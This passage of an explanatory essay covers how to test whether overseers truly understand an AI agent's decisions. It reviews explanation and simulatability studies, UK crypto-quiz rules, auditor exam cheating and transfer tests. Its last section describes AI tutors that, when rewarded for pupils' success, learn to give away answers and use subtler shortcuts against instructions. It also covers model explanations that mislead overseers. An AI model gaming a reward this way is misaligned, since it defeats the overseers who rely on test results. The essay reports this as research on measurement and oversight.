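For the engineer who scores 85%, this is 5/20, or a quarter. An engineer who scores 80% gets zero, and one who scores below 80% gets a negative result.

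The most informative test cases are those where the rule of thumb fails. When the agent calls an ordinary change safe, an engineer who understands the agent and one who always answers "safe" will usually both be right, so the case does little to distinguish them. Suppose a test has ten changes and a pass mark of eight, and engineers who understand the agent predict each verdict correctly 90% of the time. If the employer picks the changes at random, 93% of those engineers pass, but so do 68% of the engineers who always answer "safe". If the employer instead picks five changes that the agent approves and five that it rejects, 93% of the engineers who understand the agent still pass, while those who always answer "safe" all score five and fail.

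As with planted bugs, the test needs some approved changes to catch engineers who always answer "unsafe". But a balanced test has a much higher share of rejections than the engineer sees at work, so the score doesn't show how often the engineer would predict correctly on the job.

### Common rules of thumb

Overseers can use several other rules besides giving the commonest answer:

- Previous answer: the overseer assumes that an alteration will make no difference.
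- Own opinion: the overseer decides whether the change is safe and assumes the agent will agree. This works well when both are usually right. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes instructions that warn AI predictors against this rule, because the model whose answers they are predicting makes mistakes even on questions that look simple.
- One salient feature: the overseer has noticed that the agent often rejects changes to a file called "permissions", and predicts from the file names alone.
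- Stated confidence: the overseer assumes that the agent is right when it says it is sure.

The last rule can fail badly. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 language models to make judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to rate their confidence. The models were right 57% of the time when they reported high confidence and 68% when they reported low confidence, which they seldom did.

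A test designed to defeat one rule of thumb may still be passed with another. If the agent is nearly always right, for example, engineers can do well on a test with equal numbers of approvals and rejections by giving their own opinion. The employer also needs to include cases where the agent approves something unsafe or rejects something sound. A question's wording can also give away its answer, as in multiple-choice quizzes.

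### Which explanations improved predictions

Hase and Bansal balanced their tests so that three of these rules would not work. Students predicted the output of two small AI systems, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and one that judged from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The system's right and wrong answers appeared equally often, as did its positive and negative ones, so neither the students' own opinion nor the most common answer would help. When a case was altered, the system's answer had a 50% chance of staying the same, so assuming that it had not changed would not help either.

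One review read, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." Most readers would call this negative, but the system classified it as positive. A program then changed "sucks" to "bothers" and made some other small edits, and the students had to predict the system's new answer, which was still positive.

The students made each set of predictions twice, first without explanations of the system's decisions and then with them. For new cases, the explanations covered separate examples that the students had studied beforehand, so they could not reveal the answers. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation:

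- LIME estimates how strongly each word or fact pushed the system towards its answer.
- Anchor gives a condition under which the system would almost always repeat its answer.
- Prototype shows a known example that the case resembles.
- Decision boundary shows a series of edits that would reverse the answer.
- Composite combines the other four.

Across 39 tests and 2,166 responses, the students' accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points. The first two columns of results and the last two divide the same responses in different ways:

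| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME's on income records and Prototype's on altered cases. With 20 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The students also answered the same questions twice, and no control group repeated them without seeing explanations, so practice may account for some of the gains. The confidence intervals are wide, typically about nine or ten points either way, so some of the other explanations may have helped too.

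The students' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations would help. Students gave LIME and Composite the highest average ratings for both kinds of data, yet Composite hardly changed their accuracy on income records. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better after explanations they had rated more highly. So an employer can't choose a report format by asking engineers which one makes the agent's reasoning clearest.

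### From predictions to real decisions

Even an explanation format that helps people predict the AI may not help them decide when to trust it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this with photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether each plate's fat content was above a certain percentage, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its decisions either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

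In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the AI's explanation, and predicted the AI's decision. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. Someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would be correct would have scored about 75%.

In the second experiment, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Those without AI help were right 46% of the time. The AI's recommendations raised this to 68%, and adding explanations raised it to 74%, about what people would have scored by copying the AI every time. The two kinds of explanation again produced similar overall scores, but when the AI was wrong, they differed in a way the prediction task had not shown. In those cases, people who saw similar plates were right 63% of the time, and people who saw ingredients were right 48% of the time.

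People's preferences also reversed. In the prediction task, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar plates, but in the decision task 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's decision forces people to study its explanation, whereas people making their own decisions can skip it. When they asked 11 people to think aloud while making real decisions, eight preferred the similar plates, the more popular choice in the prediction task. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

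Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. The experiments show that two report formats can produce equal prediction scores and still differ in how many of the AI's errors people catch. But because different people took part in the two tasks, the experiments couldn't test whether a person who predicts an AI well also decides well with its help.

### Explanations that give the answer away

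An explanation can also raise prediction scores by stating the answer. If an agent's report ends with "so this change is safe", anyone who reads it can predict the agent's verdict. Rewarding an agent when its overseer predicts correctly could encourage it to write such explanations.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, devised a score that takes this into account. They use a language model as the predictor, and have it guess each answer from the case alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. An explanation "leaks" if the predictor can get the answer from the explanation alone. For each case,

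gain = (1 if right from both, otherwise 0) − (1 if right from the case alone, otherwise 0)

The leakage-adjusted score, LAS, averages the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and then gives the two averages equal weight:

LAS = ½ (average gain when leaking + average gain when not leaking)

Suppose the predictor gets the following results on 100 of the agent's verdicts:

| Explanations | Cases | Right from case alone | Right from both | Average gain |
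|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 70 | 90 | +22 points |
| Not leaking | 10 | 6 | 4 | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 76 | 94 | +18 points |

The explanations appear to raise accuracy from 76% to 94%, but the leakage-adjusted score is only about one point because the explanations that don't state the answer mislead the predictor.

Hase and colleagues found a similar discrepancy with a set of common-sense questions. With explanations from one AI system, the predictor was right 92% of the time, but the leakage-adjusted score was −1.3, not distinguishable from zero. With human explanations, accuracy was slightly lower, at 90%, but the adjusted score was 14.7. Crowd workers tended to give higher ratings to explanations that leaked the answer, and their ratings did not follow the adjusted score.

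Hase and colleagues point out that leaking isn't necessarily a fault, since a good explanation often makes its conclusion obvious. They estimate that about 85% of the human explanations for the common-sense questions leaked. In a second set of human explanations, about 97% leaked. When leaks are this common, the equal weighting has a drawback, because half of the score depends on the few, unusual explanations that don't leak.

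### Predicting answers to altered questions

Asking about an altered case reduces this problem, because an explanation of the original answer does not usually state the new answer. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested language models this way. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In one real example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But it said no when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there.

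On yes-or-no questions, people's expectations matched the models' answers 77% to 84% of the time. These figures cover only the altered questions that the explanation seemed to answer, about 59% of the total. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people would predict without the explanations. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so people who relied on their own knowledge might have done nearly as well. Explanations that people found plausible were hardly any better for prediction than implausible ones.

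In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of five. Some people correctly assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its original answer, then changed their minds because of a persuasive detail in the explanation that did not affect GPT-4's next answer. An overseer who reads the agent's report could likewise become much more confident but barely better at predicting the agent's decisions.

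In the same study, AI predictors gained far more from explanations than people did. The weaker of the two AI predictors improved by about 30 percentage points and the stronger by about 15. AI and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, while random guessers would agree 50% of the time. Most of the larger recent experiments use AI predictors, so their results may overstate how much explanations help people.

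Mayne and colleagues used five AI predictors and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them from real medical and business data. In most pairs, the cases differed in no more than two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. The predictors saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without the model's explanation. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, closing 35% of the gap to perfect accuracy (9.55 of 27.5 percentage points). Across all 18 models, explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap.

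Part of this gain came from correcting a bad rule of thumb. Without explanations, the predictors gave too much weight to whatever had changed. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a new answer 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%. A simple warning that small changes often make no difference might have produced some of the same improvement.

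An explanation can also help someone predict a model by helping them solve the problem themselves. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested this with three small models that answered questions about short passages. Seeing the Llama model's step-by-step reasoning raised an AI predictor's accuracy by 24 percentage points when it predicted Llama's other answers, and by an average of 18 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

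Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern when they swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. In the GPT-5 family, models' own explanations closed 36% of the gap and the substitutes closed 32%. The difference is small but consistent across model families, so a model's explanations seem to contain some information about that model.

A model's explanations of its decisions can also be seriously misleading. GPT-5.2 considered a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to go straight, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. All five predictors were wrong about the altered case for about 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. Some of the predictors might have been wrong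 without the explanation too.

Predictions of written output are harder to score, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries, but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions.

Tools that read a model's internal activity have not solved the problem either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and tested which edits to the prompt would change it. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function whose inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made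 the mistake in only one of 30.

An AI predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether various edits would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools for reading the model's internal activity than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. An engineer who reads that the agent "considered permissions" could be in the same position, because the phrase doesn't show whether the agent would have rejected the change if the permission check had been missing.

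### When a rule of thumb is good enough

A rule of thumb that predicts well everywhere that matters may be a kind of understanding. Experienced mechanics rely on such rules, and nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches its answers. If the agent calls a change safe whenever its tests pass, an engineer who predicts by that rule has discovered how the agent decides. It would be odd to fail that engineer for lacking a more complicated theory.

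But "everywhere that matters" has to include rare and costly cases. Suppose the agent reviews 1,000 changes a year and is right about 990 of them, but calls the other ten safe when they would expose people's payslips. One engineer assumes that the agent is always right, and so never checks its work. A second engineer has noticed that the agent can overlook problems in jobs that run later, and checks the 48 changes that include one. Eight of these have a dangerous fault, and the other 40 are fine. Assume that each check costs $100 and finds any fault, and that each fault the company releases costs it $50,000:

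| Engineer | Correct predictions about the agent | Faults released | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the agent is right | 990 (99%) | 10 | $500,000 |
| Expects errors in delayed jobs | 958 (95.8%) | 2 | $104,800 |

The first engineer predicts the agent more accurately but costs the company almost five times as much. Correcting for the base rate doesn't help, because the second engineer's corrected score is (95.8 − 99)/(100 − 99), or −320%. Both the raw and corrected scores give every wrong prediction the same weight. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own measure, which describes average cases and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst cases.

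The reply is partly right, because the second engineer is also using a rule of thumb. But this engineer is a better overseer because they know where the simpler rule fails. Learning this from experience is slow. If 1% of changes contain a fault that the agent misses, an engineer who reviews 100 changes has a 37% chance of never seeing one. An engineer who can work out why delayed jobs are hard to review may foresee the problem.

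A prediction test that uses randomly chosen changes would usually miss this difference. In a random sample of 50 changes, there is a 61% chance that none contains such a fault. The employer would have to collect or build such cases, balance them with similar faults that the agent catches, and report the score on them separately.

The agent may also give different verdicts on the same change, so the employer should run it several times on each change. If it calls a change safe in six runs out of ten, even an engineer who understands it perfectly can't reliably predict a single run. Karvonen and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out unclear cases. They counted an edit as changing a model's behaviour if it moved the rate of that behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less.

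## Coaching in investor quizzes and auditors' exams

The payroll engineer has so far taken every test alone, but other people often have a stake in the result. Suppose a team leader can't release the payslip change until the engineer passes a quiz. The leader might spend an hour explaining the overnight job, or forward the answers from a colleague who took the quiz that morning. Either would raise the engineer's score, but the forwarded answers would teach almost nothing. Coaching is preparation that raises a test score more than it raises understanding. It can be a problem at firms that sell cryptoassets, which lose business when customers fail a quiz, and at audit firms, which may have to keep staff who fail an exam off audits.

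### Quizzes for crypto customers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, requires firms to check that a customer can understand the risks of a cryptoasset before they process the customer's order. The requirement dates from October 2023, though firms could delay it until January 2024. Firms generally use a quiz. Because the firm writes the quiz, marks it and profits if the customer passes, the FCA restricts how the firm can help. The main restrictions are in the FCA's *COBS 4.12A Promotion of restricted mass market investments*, a chapter of its rulebook:

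- While the customer is answering, the firm must not give help or feedback that might affect the answers.
- After a fail, the firm may describe the gaps in the customer's knowledge, but must not reveal which answers caused the fail.
- A retake must use new questions, and these should differ enough that the customer can't infer the right answers from the earlier result.
- After a second fail, and after every later one, the customer must wait at least 24 hours.
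- The firm may mention that a retake is possible, but should not encourage the customer to take it.

The FCA explains that a customer who knew which answers were wrong could change them next time without understanding any more than before. It also advises firms to avoid yes-or-no questions and to offer at least three plausible answers, not counting "do not know". The FCA's *COBS 10 Appropriateness (for non-advised services)* lists 12 matters that the questions should cover, including the risks of losing all the money invested and of being unable to sell.

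The FCA reviewed a sample of firms and found quizzes that customers could pass without this knowledge. The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) describes one quiz in which the correct answer was always much longer than the others. In another, "all of the above" was correct every time it appeared. Some quizzes had wrong answers that nobody would believe, and some gave points to customers for rating their own knowledge highly. Others included information in the questions that taught customers during the quiz, which was meant to test what they already knew. Some firms also reused questions on retakes, usually with different answer options or the same options in a new order.

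Other quizzes left out important topics. Some firms drew questions at random from a bank, so a quiz could have several questions on one topic and none on another. If a bank has five questions on each of the 12 matters, and each quiz draws 12 of the 60 at random, there is a 31% chance that a quiz will have no question about losing all the money. Drawing one question from each topic avoids this, and the FCA praised firms that did so. It also recommended "key" questions that a customer must get right to pass. Most firms allowed at least one wrong answer, so a customer could pass while misunderstanding a risk that should have ruled out the investment.

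Some firms steered customers more openly at an earlier step, when customers declare what type of investor they are. If a customer entered a figure that did not fit the chosen category, a message encouraged them to change it to one that did. The system did not record the original figure, so anyone who checked the file later would see only an acceptable answer.

The FCA did not publish pass rates or test customers' understanding separately, so its review shows that customers at some firms could easily pass without understanding, but not how many did.

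### The arithmetic of retakes

The FCA's rules slow down retakes but do not limit their number. If someone who does not understand the risks has a chance q of passing each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of passing within k attempts = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.2, a customer has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of passing within five attempts. The table compares this customer with one who understands the risks and passes 90% of the time. The fifth column assumes that 60% of customers understand the risks, and the last column applies the FCA's minimum waits.

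| Attempts allowed | Pass rate, understand | Pass rate, do not understand | p/q | Passers who understand | Shortest time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 87% | Same day |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 2.8 | 80% | Same day |
| 3 | 99.9% | 49% | 2.0 | 75% | 1 day |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 67% | 1.5 | 69% | 3 days |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 89% | 1.1 | 63% | 8 days |

Almost everyone who understands has passed by the second attempt, so later attempts mainly let through people who don't understand. By the tenth, the firm learns little from a customer's pass that it couldn't have assumed without a quiz.

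Badly written questions make retakes more harmful. Suppose a quiz has ten questions with three options each, and the pass mark is seven. A customer who guesses at random has a 2% chance of passing on one attempt and a 9% chance of passing within five. If one wrong option on every question is obviously absurd, the customer guesses between two, and those chances rise to 17% and 61%.

Real attempts are not fully independent. If questions repeat, customers can look up the answers between attempts, and their chances of passing rise faster than the formula predicts. The chances can rise more slowly if some customers are more likely to pass than others. For example, if half of the customers who don't understand have a 40% chance on each attempt, and the other half always fail because of a firm misconception, the average chance of passing one attempt is still 20%, but only 46% of the group would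 pass within five attempts.

The FCA regards a cap on attempts as good practice, and some firms permanently lock customers out after repeated fails. A cap of three would hold the pass rate to 49% for the customers in the table who don't understand the material. But it would also exclude anyone who fails three times and then learns it properly. A firm could instead impose a much longer wait after the third fail. This would not prevent guessing, but it would give customers time to study, and many guessers would probably give up.

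### Exam misconduct at audit firms

Auditors are professional overseers who decide whether to approve accounts that a company has prepared. They must take regular training to keep their licences. The large firms run much of this training themselves, with an online exam at the end of each course.

*In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the pressure to pass training exams at KPMG's American firm. Staff had three attempts at each exam. Those who failed all three had to repeat the training and could not do audit work until they passed. Staff also knew that a fail could reduce their pay. Some who had passed sent their answers to colleagues, and partners who led audits asked their own subordinates for answers. Until November 2015, some staff also lowered the pass mark, 28 of them at least four times. Some passed with fewer than 25% of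 the questions right.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022) describes similar conduct at EY. A software flaw there had let more than 200 auditors pass exams with few correct answers, sometimes only one. EY disciplined them and issued warnings, but staff later shared answer keys, including keys to an ethics exam that accountants take to get a licence.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created to oversee the auditors of listed companies, found that senior leaders at KPMG in the Netherlands had shared answers to tests. According to the PCAOB's *In the Matter of Marc Hogeboom* (2024), the firm's head of assurance had subordinates sit with him and help while he took tests. The chairman of its supervisory board left for a meeting midway through a test, and a staff member finished it.

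The table below gives the scale of each case. The figures in its last two rows come from PCAOB (2024) and PCAOB (2025).

| Firm | Year of order | People involved | Period | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, US | 2019 | Auditors at all levels, mostly junior | Until at least 2018 | $50 million |
| EY, US | 2022 | 49 on ethics exams, hundreds on other courses | 2017–2021 | $100 million |
| EY, US (software flaw) | 2022 | More than 200 | 2012–2015 | Part of the same order |
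| KPMG, Netherlands | 2024 | Hundreds | 2017–2022 | $25 million |
| Deloitte, PwC and EY, Netherlands | 2025 | Hundreds at each firm | 2018–2022 | $8.5 million in total |

The penalties are a poor measure of how serious the cheating was, because the largest ones also punished other conduct. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) reports that KPMG had used stolen information about upcoming inspections. EY had withheld evidence of cheating from the SEC, according to the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022). KPMG Netherlands had made false statements to the PCAOB. In the US, KPMG and EY admitted the facts, while the Dutch firms neither admitted nor denied them.

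Warnings did not end the cheating. In June 2019, EY's US chair told all staff about the penalty against KPMG and reminded them not to share answers, but 91 auditors requested, used or shared answer keys after that. At KPMG Netherlands, the overwhelming majority of those involved took part at least once after the American case became public. Nobody knows how many more people would have cheated without the warnings, but EY had added no new way to detect cheating, and KPMG Netherlands monitored only whether staff had completed their courses and tests.

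### What the pass records were worth

Someone who has the answers will pass whether or not they understand the material, so their pass is no evidence either way. Many EY staff told the firm that they cheated because they were busy, and some of them may have known the material well. Others cheated because they had failed several times. Their earlier fails were evidence that they did not understand the material, but the record then showed that they had passed.

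A firm may not notice anything unusual in its overall results. Suppose 800 of a firm's 1,000 auditors understand a course, p = 0.9 and q = 0.2. If everyone works alone, 760 pass, 40 of them falsely. Now suppose a quarter of each group obtains the answers and so passes for certain:

| | Pass and understand | Pass and do not understand | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 720 | 40 | 76% |
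| A quarter have the answers | 740 | 80 | 82% |

The number of false passes doubles, but the overall pass rate rises by only six percentage points, and managers could easily mistake that rise for a result of better teaching.

Regulators relied on these records too. In 2017 the SEC found that KPMG had failed to audit an oil and gas company properly, and ordered its auditors to complete at least 12 hours of training on specific subjects. The later order found that the misconduct extended to the exams on this training. KPMG had to retest everyone who had taken it, because the existing passes were not evidence that the training had worked.

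### AI tools in an exam about AI

Auditors can now use AI to cheat on a test instead of getting help from a colleague who has already passed. *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (The Irish Times, February 2026) reported that KPMG Australia had fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI tools to cheat in an internal course about AI. The partner also had to retake the test.

Outlook Business' *KPMG Australia Partner Fined $7,000 for Using AI to Cheat in Training* reports that the partner, a registered company auditor, took the course in July 2025. Participants had to download a reference manual, and the partner uploaded it to an AI tool to help answer a question. KPMG Australia had caught 28 people misusing AI in internal tests that financial year, and all except the partner were managers or more junior staff. According to the International Accounting Bulletin, the firm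 had recently introduced stronger monitoring for AI misuse, so the count may partly reflect better detection, and it doesn't include anyone who misused AI without being caught.

The FCA's main protection against retakes is to change the questions. This also works against shared answers, because answers to an earlier test don't fit the new one. It works much less well against an AI tool that can read the manual and answer new questions.

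### Measuring coaching with a transfer test

Regulators could use emails and computer records to establish how auditors passed, but these records do not show how much the auditors knew. An examiner can find out whether preparation has raised understanding by giving a transfer test, which tests the same understanding in a form that people have not prepared for.

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz and colleagues, 1991) describes a well-known example from an American school district that was under pressure to raise its test scores. When the district replaced its standardised test, average mathematics scores among eight- and nine-year-olds fell by about half a school year. Over the next few years, as teachers became familiar with the new test, scores climbed back to roughly their old level. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, and these pupils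 scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when it was the official test.

High scores seem to have depended on which test the teachers were preparing pupils for. If pupils had simply become better at mathematics, their gains on the new test should have appeared on the old one as well. Teachers may have spent more time on topics in the new test and less on topics that appeared only in the old one, so the results need not mean that anyone cheated or that pupils learned nothing. But parents who read the rising scores as progress in mathematics as a whole would have been misled.

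An employer can make the same comparison with a simple ratio:

share of the gain that carries over = gain on the transfer test / gain on the practised test

Suppose a team of engineers spends a week preparing for the payroll quiz. Their average score rises from 50% to 80% on the quiz, and from 50% to 56% on a transfer test that asks them to find faults in a copy of the code. The gains are 30 and six points, so a fifth of the improvement carries over. To measure how much of each gain comes from taking the tests again, a second team takes both tests twice without preparing. If its scores rise by two points on each, the gains from preparation are 28 and four points, and only a seventh carries over.

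The result depends on choosing a fair transfer test. If the second test covers pensions instead of payslips, a low gain shows only that nobody taught the engineers about pensions. A test that is much harder or easier than the practised one can also hide a gain, since nearly everyone may fail or pass it both times. Differences in difficulty also mean that a point on one test may not represent the same amount of knowledge as a point on the other. Researchers often convert gains to standard deviations to make them easier to compare.

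KPMG's use of stolen inspection plans led to something close to a transfer test of its audits. The PCAOB inspects a sample of each large firm's audits, and in 2013 it found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it chose. In 2016, senior KPMG staff obtained the PCAOB's confidential list of planned inspections. Colleagues then reviewed and revised the papers for seven banks on the list, after the firm had issued its audit reports. KPMG had often been criticized for how it checked the money that banks set aside for bad loans. That year the inspectors made no such criticism and singled out two of the revised audits as examples of high quality.

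When the PCAOB learned of the leak, it inspected audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the checks on bad loans in six, according to the SEC order. The replacement banks may have been harder to audit, and inspectors who knew about the leak may have looked more closely. Inspections also assess a team's work rather than any one auditor's understanding. Even so, the change from no criticism to deficiencies in six of ten audits is strong evidence that the advance notice contributed heavily to the first result.

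AI developers face the same problem when they train a model to behave well and then test its behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments by the AI company Anthropic on older versions of its Claude models. Training a model directly on situations like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits, which served as a transfer test.

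Training that dealt with reasons carried over further. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although giving advice is different from having to act oneself. Documents about how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behaved well. This is only weak evidence about how to train auditors or engineers, because good behaviour in a model is not the same as comprehension in a person. It does show that two kinds of preparation can both raise a test score but differ greatly in what else they improve.

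### The case for open preparation

Employers give comprehension tests because they want overseers who understand, and preparing for a test can help people gain that understanding. The FCA accepts this argument. It allows firms to teach customers before a quiz but not within it, and praises firms that provide study material and tell customers which general topics they got wrong. The EY staff who kept failing would have benefited more from such help than from another attempt.

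Open preparation can also be fairer. When nobody publishes what an exam covers, people whose friends have taken it have an advantage, and newcomers may fail because they misjudged what the examiner wanted.

Whether preparation teaches anything depends largely on what the test rewards. If a crypto quiz always covers the same four of the 12 topics, a coach will soon teach only those four. If every quiz covers all 12 with new questions, the easiest way to prepare most customers may be to explain how they could lose their money. For the payroll change, a team leader could tell the engineer that the quiz will cover permissions, restarts and expired links. To answer new questions about these, the engineer would have to learn how the overnight job works. An AI coach could explain the job to the engineer, or it could look for patterns in past quizzes.

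Publishing the topics is much safer than letting the questions circulate. Suppose each quiz picks one of five questions at random for each topic. Ten customers who each take the quiz once and compare notes will, on average, have seen 89% of the questions between them. Someone who memorises their answers could pass almost every time. The firm would have to keep writing new questions that differ in more than their wording.

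An employer that openly prepares its overseers for a quiz can still give a few of them a transfer test they haven't prepared for, such as a short-notice interview about a change they recently approved. If people who did well on the quiz do badly in the interview, the preparation probably taught them only how to pass the quiz. The employer would have to change the interview from time to time, because overseers would start preparing for it, as the teachers in Koretz's district did for their new test.

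## AI assistants rewarded when their users succeed

Suppose the payroll company gives its engineers an AI coach and rewards it each time an engineer passes the quiz on a code change. Like a human coach, it could explain how the overnight job works or drill engineers on likely questions. Either can raise the pass rate, and the coach will learn to favor whichever raises it more.

The coach can drill engineers without intending to deceive anyone. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a system try many responses, scores the results, and adjusts the system so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A coach trained this way would drill engineers because drilling had scored well. The company could get the same result without any training by trying several coaches and keeping the one whose users passed most often.

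### What a reward for passes encourages

As before, a share u of the engineers understand the change and pass at rate p, and the rest pass at rate q. The coach's reward depends on the overall pass rate:

pass rate = up + (1 − u)q

Teaching raises u, the share of people who understand. A person who comes to understand goes from a chance q of passing to a chance p, so the reward for teaching is proportional to p − q. Drilling raises q, the chance of passing without understanding. It helps everyone who doesn't understand, so the reward for drilling is proportional to their share, 1 − u.

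Suppose 30 of 100 engineers understand the change, and those who do pass 90% of the time. The table shows what happens when the coach raises u or q by ten percentage points, with a good quiz (q = 0.2) and a weak one (q = 0.6):

| | Good quiz: pass rate | Good quiz: passers who understand | Weak quiz: pass rate | Weak quiz: passers who understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coach | 41% | 66% | 69% | 39% |
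| Ten points more u (teaching) | 48% | 75% | 72% | 50% |
| Ten points more q (drilling) | 48% | 56% | 76% | 36% |

With the good quiz, teaching and drilling each add seven passes, so the coach has no reason to prefer teaching. With the weak quiz, teaching adds only three passes, while drilling still adds seven. Drilling makes a pass less trustworthy in both cases, but the coach isn't penalized for this.

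Point for point, drilling pays better than teaching whenever

1 − u > p − q

With u = 0.3 and p = 0.9, this is true for any q above 0.2. If 80% of the engineers already understood the change, q would have to exceed 0.7. The reward therefore favours drilling most when few engineers understand it, which is when the employer most needs the coach to teach.

Raising q by a point may also take less work than raising u by a point. Suppose an hour of explanation helps ten more of the 100 engineers understand the change, while an hour of practice questions raises q by 30 points. Even with the good quiz, the explanation adds seven passes and the practice questions add 21.

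Teaching also reduces the gain from drilling, and vice versa. Once drilling has raised q from 0.2 to 0.6, teaching ten more engineers adds three passes instead of seven. If the coach instead first teaches 40 more engineers, raising q by ten percentage points adds three passes instead of seven. An early habit of either teaching or drilling could therefore persist.

Most real help is harder to classify. A good explanation of the permission checks both teaches the engineer and prepares them for a likely question. A coach can also raise p by helping people who understand the change explain it clearly, and few employers would object to that.

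### Tutors that give away the answer

Researchers have trained AI tutors with a reward of this kind. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used a small language model as the tutor and another as the pupil. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The tutor and the pupil discussed a mathematics problem for up to 16 turns.
2. The pupil attempted the same problem several times, with the conversation still available to it.
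3. AI judges read the conversation and objected if the tutor had given away the solution or taught badly in other ways.

The tutor then received

reward = share of the pupil's answers that were correct − λ if any judge objected

where λ is a penalty that the researchers set in advance. They tried several values and tested each tutor on 500 new problems, with a different AI model judging whether it gave away the solution:

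| Tutor | Rise in pupil's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| Judges' verdict only, no reward for success | 7.6 points | 3.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the rate at which the tutor gave away solutions. It also produced the largest rise in the pupil's success, because a pupil who can reread the answer during the test usually gets it right. An employer who saw only the success rates would choose this tutor.

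The penalty greatly reduced giveaways, though not steadily. Tutors gave away the solution in 10.6% of conversations at λ = 0.75 but in 18.4% at λ = 1. Success rose less with a large penalty, but this may not mean that the pupil learned less, since part of the original rise came from copying. At λ = 1.5, even if every giveaway turned certain failure into certain success, giveaways would account for at most 5.4 of the 21.2 points. At least about 16 points therefore came from conversations in which the judge found no giveaway.

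The penalty for telling the pupil the answer must be larger if the judges often miss it. Suppose the pupil succeeds 90% of the time after hearing the answer and 60% after hints. Without a penalty, the average reward is 0.9 for telling and 0.6 for hinting. A penalty of 0.5 cuts the reward for telling to 0.4 if the judges always catch it. If they catch it half the time, the average reward for telling is 0.65, which is still higher than for hinting. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors with low penalties also used less obvious shortcuts, such as reducing a step to "2+3=?", even when their instructions forbade it.

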